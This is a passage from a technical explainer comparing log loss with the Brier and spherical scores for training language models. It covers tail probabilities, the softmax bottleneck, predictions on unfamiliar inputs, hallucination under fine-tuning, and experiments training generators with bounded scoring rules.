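So far the model could always produce the forecast that minimizes the expected loss. Suppose instead that only two models are available, and that three outcomes have true probabilities of 0.9, 0 and 0.1. The broad model predicts (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and the sharp model predicts (0.998, 0.001, 0.001).

The broad model has an expected log loss of 0.621 and the sharp model has 0.693, so log loss favours the broad model. The Brier and spherical scores favour the sharp one. The Brier shortfalls are 0.140 for the broad model and 0.019 for the sharp one, and the spherical shortfalls are 0.061 and 0.005. The complaint against log loss is correct in this case, because log loss penalises giving a real outcome a hundredth of its true probability more than putting 20% of the probability on an impossible outcome.

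The three scores rank the two available models differently because neither model has the right total probability for the second and third outcomes together. Being unable to tell those outcomes apart isn't enough to cause this. If the model could use any distribution that gives them equal probability, (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) would be best under all three scores, for the same reason that all three gave the same answer for the 5% reserve. The log loss ranking is also fairly sensitive to the sharp model's exact probabilities. The two models would tie on log loss if the sharp model gave the second and third outcomes about 0.0021 each instead of 0.001.

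Which model is better depends on how its samples are used. Someone who reads a single sample gets nonsense one time in five from the broad model and one time in a thousand from the sharp one. But someone who draws 20 samples hoping to find the third outcome will succeed 99% of the time with the broad model and 2% of the time with the sharp one.

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study how such errors build up over a whole text. They measure a model's error by its squared Hellinger distance from the true distribution and compare it with the error of the best available model. In the three-outcome example, the broad model's error is 0.247 and the sharp model's is 0.085, so log loss selects a model with 2.9 times the error of the best one. They ask how this ratio grows with the number of tokens, H.

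If one of the available models matches the source exactly, training with log loss finds it at a rate that doesn't depend on H, the length of the texts in tokens. Otherwise, the ratio of the selected model's error to the best available model's error can grow in proportion to H, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. For example, if the best available model has an error of 0.0001 and the texts are 1,000 tokens long, log loss may select a model with an error on the order of 0.1. The ratio can be infinite if some models give zero probability to things the source does.

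Rohatgi and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the ratio, roughly H·ln(W)/δ, where W is the largest factor by which any available model underestimates a true token probability and δ is again the acceptable chance of failure. The factor ln(W) reflects log loss's sensitivity to omission. They reduce this factor by mixing a small share of the source's own probability into each model's before taking the logarithm, which prevents any single token from dominating the loss. This requires knowing the source's probabilities, so it suits distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one.

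The factor H is harder to remove. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that fits a text one token at a time can incur it, so replacing log loss with a token-by-token Brier score does not avoid it. The proof has two limitations. It uses models that share no parameters between positions, unlike the transformers behind most language models, and the best available model in its example has an error of only 2 to the power −H. They also point out that when the true distribution is among the available models, log loss depends less on text length than squared error does.

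One method keeps the ratio constant at any length. It compares models by their probabilities for whole texts and replaces the logarithm with a bounded function, which limits the effect of any single text. But it has to search over pairs of competing models, which is impractical for large networks. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant ratio, even for simple models that only adjust the weights on fixed features.

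### What training leaves in the tail

Hewitt and colleagues propose a simple picture of a trained language model. In each context, its distribution is a mixture:

p = λ × truth + (1 − λ) × noise

The noise is nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. If λ is 0.8 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, an impossible token gets a probability of about four in a million.

Their explanation starts from log loss's heavy penalty for omission. To keep the loss low on new text, a model must either learn exactly which words are impossible or leave some probability on everything. They suggest that ordinary training encourages the second, because language models often see each text only once, so every update uses new text that may contain surprises. This spread is largely the same reserve for unseen words, and log loss is only partly responsible for it, because minimizing the Brier score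 also requires a reserve if surprises really do occur.

In the 5-gram demonstration described earlier, Hewitt and colleagues' model wrote locally coherent text without such noise and incoherent text with it. But they added the noise themselves, so the demonstration doesn't show that neural networks contain it.

If a model gives every token at least λ times its true probability, its distribution can be written as a mixture of the true distribution, with weight λ, and a noise distribution, with weight 1 − λ. This works because subtracting λ times the true distribution leaves a nonnegative remainder that sums to 1 − λ. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that such a model cannot overestimate any token's probability by more than 1 − λ. The claims that λ is close to 1 and that the noise is nearly uniform do not follow from this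 and could be false.

Both look doubtful as general claims. Finlayson and colleagues show that GPT-2 gives some implausible tokens more probability than plausible ones after the word "Taylor", which suggests that the errors have structure. ELF, the diffusion model described earlier, used the rarest words at 0.30 times the human rate, whereas a mixture with λ = 0.8 would use them at no less than 0.8 times that rate, but Hewitt and colleagues were describing autoregressive models. They also assume that the noise is weaker in contexts where many continuations are possible, which they call "probably the most tenuous assumption".

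Finlayson and colleagues trace some of the structure to the output layer. A network summarizes each context in a hidden state of d numbers, and a fixed matrix turns these into one logit for each token. Since d is usually far smaller than the vocabulary, the logits cannot all vary independently, a limit called the softmax bottleneck. A table of the model's log probabilities for every token in every context therefore has rank at most d + 1, while a table of the true log probabilities may have a much higher rank.

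One toy model has three tokens and a hidden state that is a single number, h. The logits are 0.55h, 0.71h and 0.29h. If the true probabilities are 0, 0.70 and 0.30, the best fit under log loss is about (0.33, 0.50, 0.17). Even with unlimited data, the model would give about a third of the probability to the first token, which never occurs, and rank it above the third, which does.

Fitting the same toy model with the Brier score gives about (0.20, 0.78, 0.02). This removes two-fifths of the implausible mass but also cuts the third token's probability to less than a tenth of its true value. The broad and sharp models showed the same trade-off, but here it comes from the ordinary architecture of a language model.

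Finlayson and colleagues tested whether the bottleneck matters in practice by building a sampler that uses the output matrix to work out which tokens must have a nonzero true probability if the model is the best log-loss fit. They compared it with a sampler that cuts off tokens by probability alone, using four sizes of GPT-2. With settings that kept only a few tokens, the new sampler scored 1.8 to 2.8 points higher on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human text on which these systems scored between 85 and 93. At less restrictive settings, the results varied with model size, and human judges only slightly preferred the new sampler. Using more of the matrix improved the scores, which is the best evidence that the bottleneck causes some of the errors. The test is indirect because nobody knows the true probabilities.

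More recent work suggests that the bottleneck puts a weaker limit on what a model can represent than the toy example implies. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that a hidden state of two numbers can give the most likely token in every context its correct probability, to any desired precision. It cites a 2026 result by Basri and Jacobs that extends this to more of the most probable tokens. Any unavoidable error would then fall mostly in the tail.

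Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer does more damage during training. The loss produces a correction for every token's logit, and these corrections must pass back through the output matrix to reach the rest of the network. In models from five families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, this step removed 95% to 99% of the correction, measured by norm. In Llama 3.1 70B, a larger share of the correction concerned tokens with low predicted probability after this step, and that share resembled random noise. They did not measure how much this distorts the final tail probabilities.

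Godey and Artzi showed that a model can produce nonsense even in a trivial language. Each text in this language repeats a single symbol, so the model only has to copy the previous token. They trained a network of 106 million parameters, which could in principle do this almost perfectly. With 16,384 symbols, the network repeated the right one. With 32,768 it sometimes produced a wrong symbol, and with 131,072 it mostly did, although each symbol appeared about 300 times in the training data. None of the learning rates they tried fixed this at the largest size. This leaves optimization as the explanation, since neither missing evidence nor limited capacity accounts for the failure.

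Godey and Artzi trained only with log loss, but their argument about lost corrections applies to any loss that reaches the network through the logits. There is some reason to expect the Brier score to remove probability from the tail more slowly. When only one next token is possible, log loss lowers each wrong token's logit with a gradient equal to that token's probability. If many wrong tokens together hold 1% of the probability, the Brier score's gradient is about a fiftieth as large, and this fraction shrinks as their total probability falls.

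## Predicting what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs

Even a strictly proper loss does not constrain a network's predictions on inputs that the source never produces. In practice, those predictions often follow a pattern, and someone who knows the training data can sometimes work out the model's fallback prediction in advance.

### The best prediction that ignores the input

Suppose 50% of a classifier's training examples have label A, 30% have B and 20% have C. If the classifier had to give the same forecast for every input, one forecast would have the lowest average training loss. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call this forecast the optimal constant solution. The table gives the average loss of three candidate forecasts.

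| Constant forecast for A, B, C | Log (nats) | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.030 | 0.620 | −0.616 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.099 | 0.667 | −0.577 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.122 | 0.680 | −0.585 |

The log, Brier and spherical losses all have the same best constant forecast, which is the mix of labels in the training data. This is true of any strictly proper loss, because a constant forecast is in effect a forecast of a label drawn at random from that mix. An improper loss can make the constant sharper. The linear score, for example, would put all the probability on the most common label. For a network that predicts a number under squared error, the best constant is the average of the training targets.

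Kang and colleagues propose that when a network's inputs have many components, as images do, its predictions move toward this constant as the inputs become less like the training data. They trained networks on eight datasets, including photographs, faces, skin lesions and Amazon reviews, and tested them on shifted versions, such as sketches in place of photographs. They used convolutional networks for the images and a small transformer called DistilBERT for the reviews. The training losses were log loss, squared error and a Gaussian likelihood loss, under which the network predicts both a number and the margin of error for that number.

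To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a second, simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The more easily this classifier could tell them apart, the closer the first network's predictions were to the constant. This trend was fairly consistent across datasets, architectures and losses. They did not test the Brier score on probabilities or the spherical score. Those losses can be calculated to have the same constant as log loss, but it is unknown whether networks trained with them approach it equally fast as inputs become less familiar.

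A simpler explanation is that unfamiliar inputs just make a network's outputs smaller. Small logits give a nearly even spread over the labels, which matches the constant prediction when the labels are balanced. The Gaussian models are evidence against this explanation, because their predicted margin of error grew on unfamiliar inputs.

### Why the drift happens, and when it doesn't

Each layer of a network multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector, which is the same for every input. In trained networks, the matrices respond mainly to the few directions that training inputs use. An unfamiliar input's features lie partly outside those directions, so they shrink from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. Kang and colleagues computed what their digit and object classifiers would output if the features in a late layer were zero, and the result closely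 matched the constant. Unfamiliar inputs' features also shrank in a larger network trained on ImageNet photographs and in small networks with and without normalization layers, which rescale features.

Their theory covers only part of this. For a simplified network with two labels, they prove that the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. The bias therefore approximates the constant only if those examples have the same label mix as the whole training set.

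In two of Kang and colleagues' experiments, the predictions moved further from the constant. One tested a digit classifier on adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to cause errors. The other added scattered bright and dark pixels to photographs of faces and tested a model that predicts age. Blurring the same photographs moved the predictions toward the constant. Kang and colleagues suggest that the age model had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, since it predicted higher ages as the noise increased. In both experiments, the features grew instead of shrinking. Unfamiliar inputs don't always produce the drift toward the constant, so anyone relying on it could check the size of the late-layer features on the inputs that matter.

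### Making caution the fallback

If a model will revert to a constant, a designer can try to choose a harmless one. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action on CIFAR10, a set of images in ten classes. The reward was 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. The reward for naming any given class averages 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 over the training set, so a network that has reverted to these averages abstains. With the A, B and C mix, the averages would be −1.5, −2.5 and −3.0, so it would still abstain. If one label made up more than 80% of the data, however, its average reward would be positive and the network would guess that label.

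On four image datasets, the reward predictors abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar. They earned about as much as ordinary classifiers on familiar images and increasingly more on unfamiliar ones. But the ordinary classifiers always named the most likely class and had no option to abstain. A log-loss classifier that reverts to probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives its user enough information to be cautious, because the user can calculate that naming A has an expected reward of −1.5. The user could then abstain whenever the top probability is below 0.8. Kang and colleagues used a classifier with such a threshold as their upper bound for comparison, although they calibrated it on the shifted images, which a real user would not have. The benefit comes from penalizing wrong answers, which a designer can do in the loss or after training.

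### Networks that diverge

Some networks do not revert to the optimal constant. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. A network of ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero, continues in a straight line outside that range. It predicts roughly 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. A network of GELU units, a smoother variant common in transformers, returned about 1,100 at x = 200 instead of 40,000. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The optimal constant would be about 3, the average of x² over the training range, so a network that settles on a constant does not necessarily settle on the optimal one.

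Rocha and colleagues accept Kang and colleagues' finding and limit their own claim to networks with unbounded numerical outputs and no normalization. Softmax outputs cannot diverge because they are probabilities, and normalization layers limit the size of the features. But if the logits keep growing, the softmax probabilities approach certainty on a single label. Rocha and colleagues cite an earlier proof that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from their data. In a language model, the normalization just before the output matrix guards against this by keeping the logits bounded, though they may still be large.

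A network can also extrapolate correctly. A ReLU network trained on the absolute value of x does so almost perfectly, because the true function is made of straight lines. *Into the danger zone* (2026) reports that, if the function being learned is regular enough, errors outside the training distribution fall as data increase, though more slowly than errors inside it. Its examples include a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and the equations of fluid flow. The equivalent condition for text is hard to state, since adding "not" can change everything that follows.

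### A language model's two fallbacks

For next-token prediction, the optimal constant prediction is each token's overall frequency in the training data. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) points out that this minimizes log loss when there is no context, and proposes initializing the output layer's bias to produce it.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found signs of the same fallback in Pythia 410M, a small open model. The more spread out its predictions were, the closer they came to the overall token frequencies. Some neurons in the last layer contribute to this. "Entropy neurons" add length to the hidden state in directions that the output matrix almost ignores. The normalization step then scales the whole state down, which shrinks the logits, much as shrinking features do in Kang and colleagues' account. "Token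 frequency neurons" move the prediction toward or away from the overall frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues used ordinary web text, so their results concern uncertain predictions in general, not unfamiliar inputs specifically.

This fallback can be calibrated, just as a forecast that always gives the long-run frequency of rain can be, but it can still put a lot of probability on implausible tokens. It gives "the" and the comma their usual frequencies, even though most such tokens are wrong in any particular sentence, so repeatedly sampling from it produces incoherent text.

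Chatbots rarely answer a hard question with incoherent text, because fine-tuning on example answers has taught them what an answer looks like. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) argues that this fine-tuning creates another fallback. Some fine-tuning questions require facts that the base model never learned. The model cannot easily connect those questions to their answers, but it can still lower its loss by learning what sort of answer such questions get. This "blind guess" is an optimal constant for the unfamiliar examples alone, and the model repeats it when a new question is unfamiliar.

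They tested this by training Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta, on two versions of a set of multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. In both versions, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first version, but were half B and half C in the second. Both resulting models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached 50% B and 50% C.

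The experiment on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, is closer to practice. Kang and colleagues counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model got it wrong in more than 6 of 12 attempts. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" increasingly gave that reply instead. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to random questions, and its rate of abstaining did not depend on familiarity. This suggests that the number of "I don't know" answers in the training data matters less than which questions they are paired with.

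### Using this when fine-tuning

Someone fine-tuning a model can apply the result by asking the base model each training question several times. If the model usually answers incorrectly, the label should be the reply wanted from the fine-tuned model on unfamiliar questions. They have to repeat this for each base model, because a question that is unfamiliar to one may be familiar to another.

In reinforcement learning, the reward for abstaining also affects whether a model guesses or abstains on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options averages −1.75. Their model guessed on unfamiliar questions when the reward for abstaining was −3, and abstained when it was 0. Abstaining is better than a random guess at any reward above −1.75, but a higher reward also discourages answers that are probably right.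 At 0, answering has the higher expected reward only if the model is more than 60% likely to be right, and at −1 the threshold is 40%. Their models already abstained on 40% to 50% of questions before reinforcement learning began, so there were abstentions to reward.

Long answers are harder, because a good fallback leaves out the doubtful details and keeps the rest. Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward model, a network that estimates how factual an answer is. A reward model has a fallback too, and if the unfamiliar examples in its training data are mostly true, it gives high rewards to unfamiliar claims whether or not they are true. To avoid this, they trained the reward model on answers sampled from Llama 2 7B itself, which are mostly wrong on subjects unfamiliar to that model. They compared it with a reward model trained on answers from GPT-3.5.

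In biographies, the share of true facts was 47% after ordinary fine-tuning, 53% after reinforcement learning with the GPT-3.5-based reward model, and 64% after reinforcement learning with the cautious reward model. For plots of books and films, the shares were 45%, 54% and 80%. The model trained with the cautious reward model produced at least as many true facts as the ordinary fine-tuned model, so its higher share was not merely the result of writing less.

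Later work gives a second reason to be careful with unfamiliar examples. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on known facts that were absent from the fine-tuning data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. It stayed stable when the new facts were left out. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) proposes adding a few known examples late in training, which takes less work than filtering all the data. Models also don't seem to become cautious on their own. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that they make confident wrong predictions as soon as they start to acquire facts.

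### Training on altered prefixes

One can also try to make unfamiliar contexts resemble familiar ones instead of choosing a fallback. In *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) pick a few words in the text so far, insert synonyms of them at random positions, and have the model predict the next token from the altered text. They do this during both training and generation. The resulting prediction averages over nearby versions of the context, so contexts with similar altered versions get similar predictions.

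Two models from the same class can agree on every training context and still disagree on a context some distance away. Cen and colleagues call the largest such disagreement "extrapolation uncertainty". They prove that altering the context can reduce it, and can remove it if every new context leads to the same altered versions as some training context. Low extrapolation uncertainty doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, though. If every model in a class reverted to the same constant outside the training data, the extrapolation uncertainty there would be zero, however poor the constant was.

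The explicit bound is also weak at realistic settings. If each token is replaced with probability β, two such models can differ by at most 2(1 − β) in total variation distance on a context one token away from the training data. That distance never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only when β is above 0.5. The main language experiments inserted synonyms at an intensity of 0.025.

In a simulation, Cen and colleagues found that altering the context reduced errors in predicting what follows tokens missing from the training data. They drew each token's true successors independently, so the data contained no information about what follows a missing token. The improvement on these tokens must therefore come from a better default guess.

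The experiments on real text are more encouraging. Cen and colleagues trained three models on a small set of Wikipedia articles, then had them continue other texts, including web pages from WebText and Reddit stories from WritingPrompts. They compared these continuations with human ones using MAUVE, which here runs from 0 to 1.

| Model and test text | Log | Log, altered | Brier | Brier, altered |
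|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, WebText | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2, WebText | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B, WebText | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| OPT-125M, WritingPrompts | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2, WritingPrompts | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B, WritingPrompts | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Altering the context improved every score, usually by more than switching between log loss and the Brier score did. With altered contexts, the Brier score beat log loss in all six rows. Standard errors were as high as 0.05, so some of the smaller gaps may be noise. Another table in the paper lists GPT-2 at 0.695 in what looks like the same setting as the 0.57 above. The fluent samples suggest that the models started from pretrained weights. If so, WebText was already familiar to GPT-2, since OpenAI collected it to train that model.

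For GPT-2 on WebText, altering the context only during training or only during use brought no significant gain. The method therefore requires altering users' text after deployment too, which could be a problem when exact wording matters. *Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM* (2026) replaces the hand-made alterations with a small network that learns what to add to the context's embeddings.

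### From one prediction to a long text

A language model has to continue from whatever it has sampled, whereas a classifier makes only one prediction. Suppose a language model has not learned where an obscure chemist was born and falls back on the overall frequencies of birthplaces. Its prediction may be well calibrated. Once it has sampled "London", though, it is continuing a biography of someone born in London, which is a familiar kind of text, so its next predictions can be confident even though it has no more information about the chemist than before. One wrong guess can therefore lead to errors throughout a long text, even if the model predicts every later token confidently.

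In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied what models write when their knowledge runs out. They asked for lists of 25 items on topics with at most 15 correct answers, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. Models from the Pythia, Llama and OLMo families usually gave correct items first, then invented ones, and finally repeated themselves. Larger models and models with more training invented more and repeated less. When asked about a person who did not exist, Pythia models with under a billion parameters invented about 15% of their answers, larger ones invented over 30%, and none abstained.

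The models kept writing well-formed lists after they ran out of facts, which doesn't look like a drift toward overall token frequencies. This fits the fine-tuning results better than the classifier results, although many of Ivgi and colleagues' models had no fine-tuning and must have learned the list format from the prompt and ordinary text.

Prompting the models to be cautious did little good, and nearly all the instruction-tuned ones invented more when told to list only facts they were sure of. Llama 3 70B was a partial exception in the main experiment. Its instruction-tuned version often stopped early or changed the subject, but the items it did list were about as likely to be invented as before.

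## Training a language model with the Brier or spherical score

Most of the models described so far were trained with log loss. Shao and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to train language generators with other scoring rules.

### From whole texts to single tokens

The Brier loss on a whole text includes the squared probability of every text the model could have written. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ texts of 100 tokens, which is too many to sum over. Even if the sum were easy to compute, it would not help much, because the loss would hardly change as the model improved. If a model gives each correct token a probability of about 0.1, it gives a 100-token text a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the loss is almost exactly 1.

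Shao and colleagues instead score each next-token prediction and add up the results. The softmax already computes a probability for every token, so the sum of squares adds little work. For log loss, the total equals the whole-text score, because the log of a product is the sum of the logs. For the Brier and spherical scores, the total differs from the whole-text score but has the same optimum.

### How each loss reacts to a surprise

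An optimizer changes a model's predictions through the logits, so the speed of learning depends on how steeply the loss changes with each logit. The slope of the Brier loss with respect to a token's probability p(j) is 2(p(j) − 1) if the token occurred and 2p(j) if it did not. Under a softmax, raising one logit also lowers every other token's probability. By the chain rule, the slope for token k's logit is p(k) times the gap between token k's own slope and the average slope, weighted by the model's probabilities. If token i occurred, the slopes are:

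- log: p(i) − 1 for token i, and p(k) for any other token k
- Brier: −2p(i)L for token i, where L is the Brier loss itself, and 2p(k)(p(k) + p(i) − Σ p(j)²) for any other token k
- spherical: −(p(i)/‖p‖)(1 − p(i)²/‖p‖²) for token i, and p(i)p(k)²/‖p‖³ for any other token k

For the correct token, the Brier and spherical slopes contain a factor of p(i), so they are close to zero when the model gives that token a low probability. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to a wrong token, 0.001 to the correct one, and 0.00001 to each of 9,900 others. The table shows how much one step of gradient descent would change the logits, per unit of learning rate.

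| Token | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token (0.001) | +0.999 | +0.0036 | +0.0011 |
| Wrong favourite (0.9) | −0.900 | −0.164 | −0.0011 |
| Each other token (0.00001) | −0.00001 | +0.000016 | about 0 |

When the model favours a wrong token, the spherical loss barely changes the model's probabilities. The Brier loss mainly lowers the wrong token's probability, and the freed probability is shared among all the other tokens roughly in proportion to what they already have. The correct token's probability therefore grows only about 2% faster than a nonsense token's. Under log loss, it grows 2.2 times as fast as the nonsense token's.

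The same factor makes it hard for the model to learn tokens that it wrongly gives almost no probability. If a token's true probability is 0.001 and the model gives it 0.000001, the average gradient on its logit has a magnitude of about 0.001 under log loss and two to four billionths under the Brier loss. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) describes the two-outcome case, where squared error cannot exceed 1 and is not convex. A bounded loss has to level off for very wrong predictions, so its gradient there is close to zero.

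The Brier loss has a much larger gradient when tokens have similar probabilities than when one token has nearly all the probability. With two candidates, the gradient with respect to the correct token's logit has size 4p(1 − p)², where p is that token's probability, and is largest at p = 1/3.

Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, calculate how much this slows training. In their simplest setting, each input has exactly one correct label out of K, and the model starts by giving every label equal probability. For a label with frequency π, the time the model takes to give it a probability of one half is of order (ln K)/π under log loss and K/π under the Brier loss. With 50,000 labels, their formulas give about 12/π and 50,000/π. (They use half the Brier loss defined here, and the full loss would halve the Brier figure.) The model learns common labels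 first under either loss, but under the Brier loss it may have learned almost nothing about rare labels when training ends.

This theory assumes plain gradient descent and that the right answer is never ambiguous. Language models usually train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's steps. This largely compensates for a gradient that is small everywhere, but not for the imbalance between surprising and expected tokens in the same batch. Tsiolis and colleagues also experimented on ImageNet photographs, but only with log loss.

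### The first experiments

Shao and colleagues trained models from scratch on two translation datasets and one summarization dataset. On all three, log loss converged fastest and gave the best results, followed by the spherical score and then the Brier score. The sizes of their gradients at the start of training follow the same order. When a model spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens, the gradient for the correct token is about 1 under log loss, 0.006 under the spherical score and 0.00006 under the Brier score. Shao and colleagues suspect that log loss benefits from its larger early gradient. They add that they took their hyperparameters from earlier work with log loss, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

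Fine-tuning gave different results. The researchers took translation models partly trained with log loss and switched the loss for the remaining steps, keeping the total number of steps the same. They also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, two 2023 models from Meta, on 52,000 instruction-following examples. The table gives BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

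| Model and task | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, English to German | 27.61 | 28.01 | 28.07 |
| Larger model, English to French | 41.92 | 42.50 | 42.09 |
| LLaMA-7B, English to German | 25.42 | 29.15 | 29.07 |
| LLaMA-7B, Chinese to English | 13.17 | 17.75 | 17.95 |
| LLaMA-13B, English to German | 29.35 | 29.54 | 29.82 |
| LLaMA-13B, Chinese to English | 16.27 | 19.99 | 19.59 |

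The gain of almost four points on English to German nearly disappeared in the 13B model, but the gain on Chinese to English remained.

Shao and colleagues found that as they fine-tuned the small English-to-German model, its Brier score, spherical score and BLEU all improved, while its log score fell sharply. This can happen if a model gives slightly more probability to ordinary tokens and far less to rare ones. Suppose the probabilities of 99 correct tokens rise from 0.80 to 0.82, and the probability of one more falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. The total Brier loss improves, but the total log loss gets worse by about 4.5 nats. Their model probably lost part of its tail in this way, but Shao and colleagues did not break down the fall in log score by token, which would be needed to confirm it.

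BLEU would not have revealed damage to the tail. The translations came from beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable partial outputs at each step and returns the best complete one. It almost never uses the tail, so a model could lose many of its rare continuations, or put more probability on nonsense, without changing its translations. The BLEU gains suggest that training with the Brier and spherical scores improves the ranking of the leading candidates, where the Brier slope is steepest, but they don't show that the tail is better.

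On MT-bench, a set of open-ended questions, the Brier and spherical versions were stronger overall, especially at extraction and reasoning, while the log version was better at writing, roleplay and STEM. A thinner tail might well hurt writing and roleplay, which have many acceptable continuations, but that wouldn't explain the STEM result. In the experiments described earlier, Cen and colleagues compared whole continuations with human text and found no consistent difference between log loss and the Brier score when the contexts were unaltered.

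### Putting a floor under the tail

Label smoothing, a common way to discourage overconfidence, replaces the observed label with a mixture that keeps most of the weight on that label and spreads a share ε evenly over all m labels. Shao and colleagues extended it to any scoring rule by averaging the score over the same mixture, which makes the smoothed target the best prediction. But they found that models trained with bounded scores may ignore the smoothing.

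The 100-label example described earlier uses 10% smoothing, which gives the correct label a target of 0.901 and each of the others 0.001. The table gives the expected scores under all three rules; higher scores are better.

| Prediction | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the smoothed target | −0.7778 | 0.8119 | 0.9011 |
| Ignores the smoothing | −∞ | 0.8020 | 0.9010 |

A softmax can't produce the second row exactly, because it never assigns a probability of exactly zero. If it gives each of the 99 labels a probability of one in a million, the log score is −1.37, a clear penalty, while the Brier score is still 0.8020.

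To restore the incentive, Shao and colleagues added a masked log term to the score. For every label whose probability is below ε/m, here 0.001, the term adds ε/m times the logarithm of that probability. The smoothed target puts no label below this floor, so the term is zero there and the score stays strictly proper. Below the floor, the term pushes a label's logit up by about 0.001 however small the label's probability is, whereas the push from the Brier score shrinks toward zero.

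They tested this on translations of TED talks from ten languages into English, starting from models trained with smoothed log loss.

| Fine-tuning | Average BLEU, Brier | Average BLEU, spherical |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 33.63 | 33.86 |
| Smoothing | 33.80 | 33.89 |
| Smoothing and masked log term | 34.49 | 34.43 |

The original models averaged 33.91, and fine-tuning with the Brier or spherical score improved on that only after Shao and colleagues added back part of the log loss.

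Smoothing gives every token the same minimum target probability, whether or not the token fits the context. With 10% smoothing, a model that learns its target exactly puts nearly 10% of its probability on tokens chosen regardless of context. Beam search rarely picks these tokens, but sampling directly from the model would pick one about once every ten tokens. The masked term restores a tail, but much of that probability is on implausible tokens. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) combines log loss with a squared penalty that pulls wrong classes' logits towards zero. This penalty also pushes the leftover probability towards an even spread.

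Keeping some ordinary log loss is more selective, because it directly raises the probability of only those tokens that occur in the data. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) trains a model to choose between options, using a weighted average of log loss and the Brier score as the loss. This average is strictly proper. The paper favors including the Brier score because its penalty for rare confident errors is bounded, but the average's penalty is still unbounded if log loss has any weight. That is useful for the tail, because with a 10% weight on log loss, the correct token in the earlier example gets a push of about 0.10 instead of 0.0036.

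### Replacing the softmax as well

The weak slope comes from combining the Brier score with a softmax. In the simplified setting of Tsiolis and colleagues, a model trained with squared error directly on the logits learns a label in time of order 1/π, regardless of the number of labels. But those logits are not probabilities, so the model gives no distribution to sample from.

Another option is entmax, a family of alternatives to softmax that includes sparsemax. Shao and colleagues show that the loss designed for entmax is the power score, up to scale and a constant, whenever the correct token has a nonzero probability. The slope of this loss is p(i) − 1 for the correct token and p(k) for the others, as with log loss, so surprising tokens keep their full effect. However, entmax can give a token a probability of exactly zero. The entmax loss can still raise that probability during training,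 although a loss computed from the probabilities alone cannot. If the probability is still zero after training, the model cannot sample the token.

Roulet, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Functions and Operators Generated by f-Divergences*, build a broader family of convex losses, each with its own replacement for softmax. They compared these losses with log loss in pretraining, fine-tuning and distillation of language models. They report that the loss with α = 1.5, halfway between log loss and the sparsemax loss, performed well across several tasks. This is the closest thing to a newer pretraining comparison, but it changes the output function along with the loss, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result for the Brier score with an ordinary softmax.

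### Models that can only be sampled

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* does without token probabilities altogether. Its system, CALM, compresses a group of K tokens into one vector and predicts the next vector. Nobody can compute the probability CALM gives to a vector, but drawing samples is easy, and the energy score needs only samples. Written as a loss, it is

2E‖x − y‖ − E‖x′ − x″‖,

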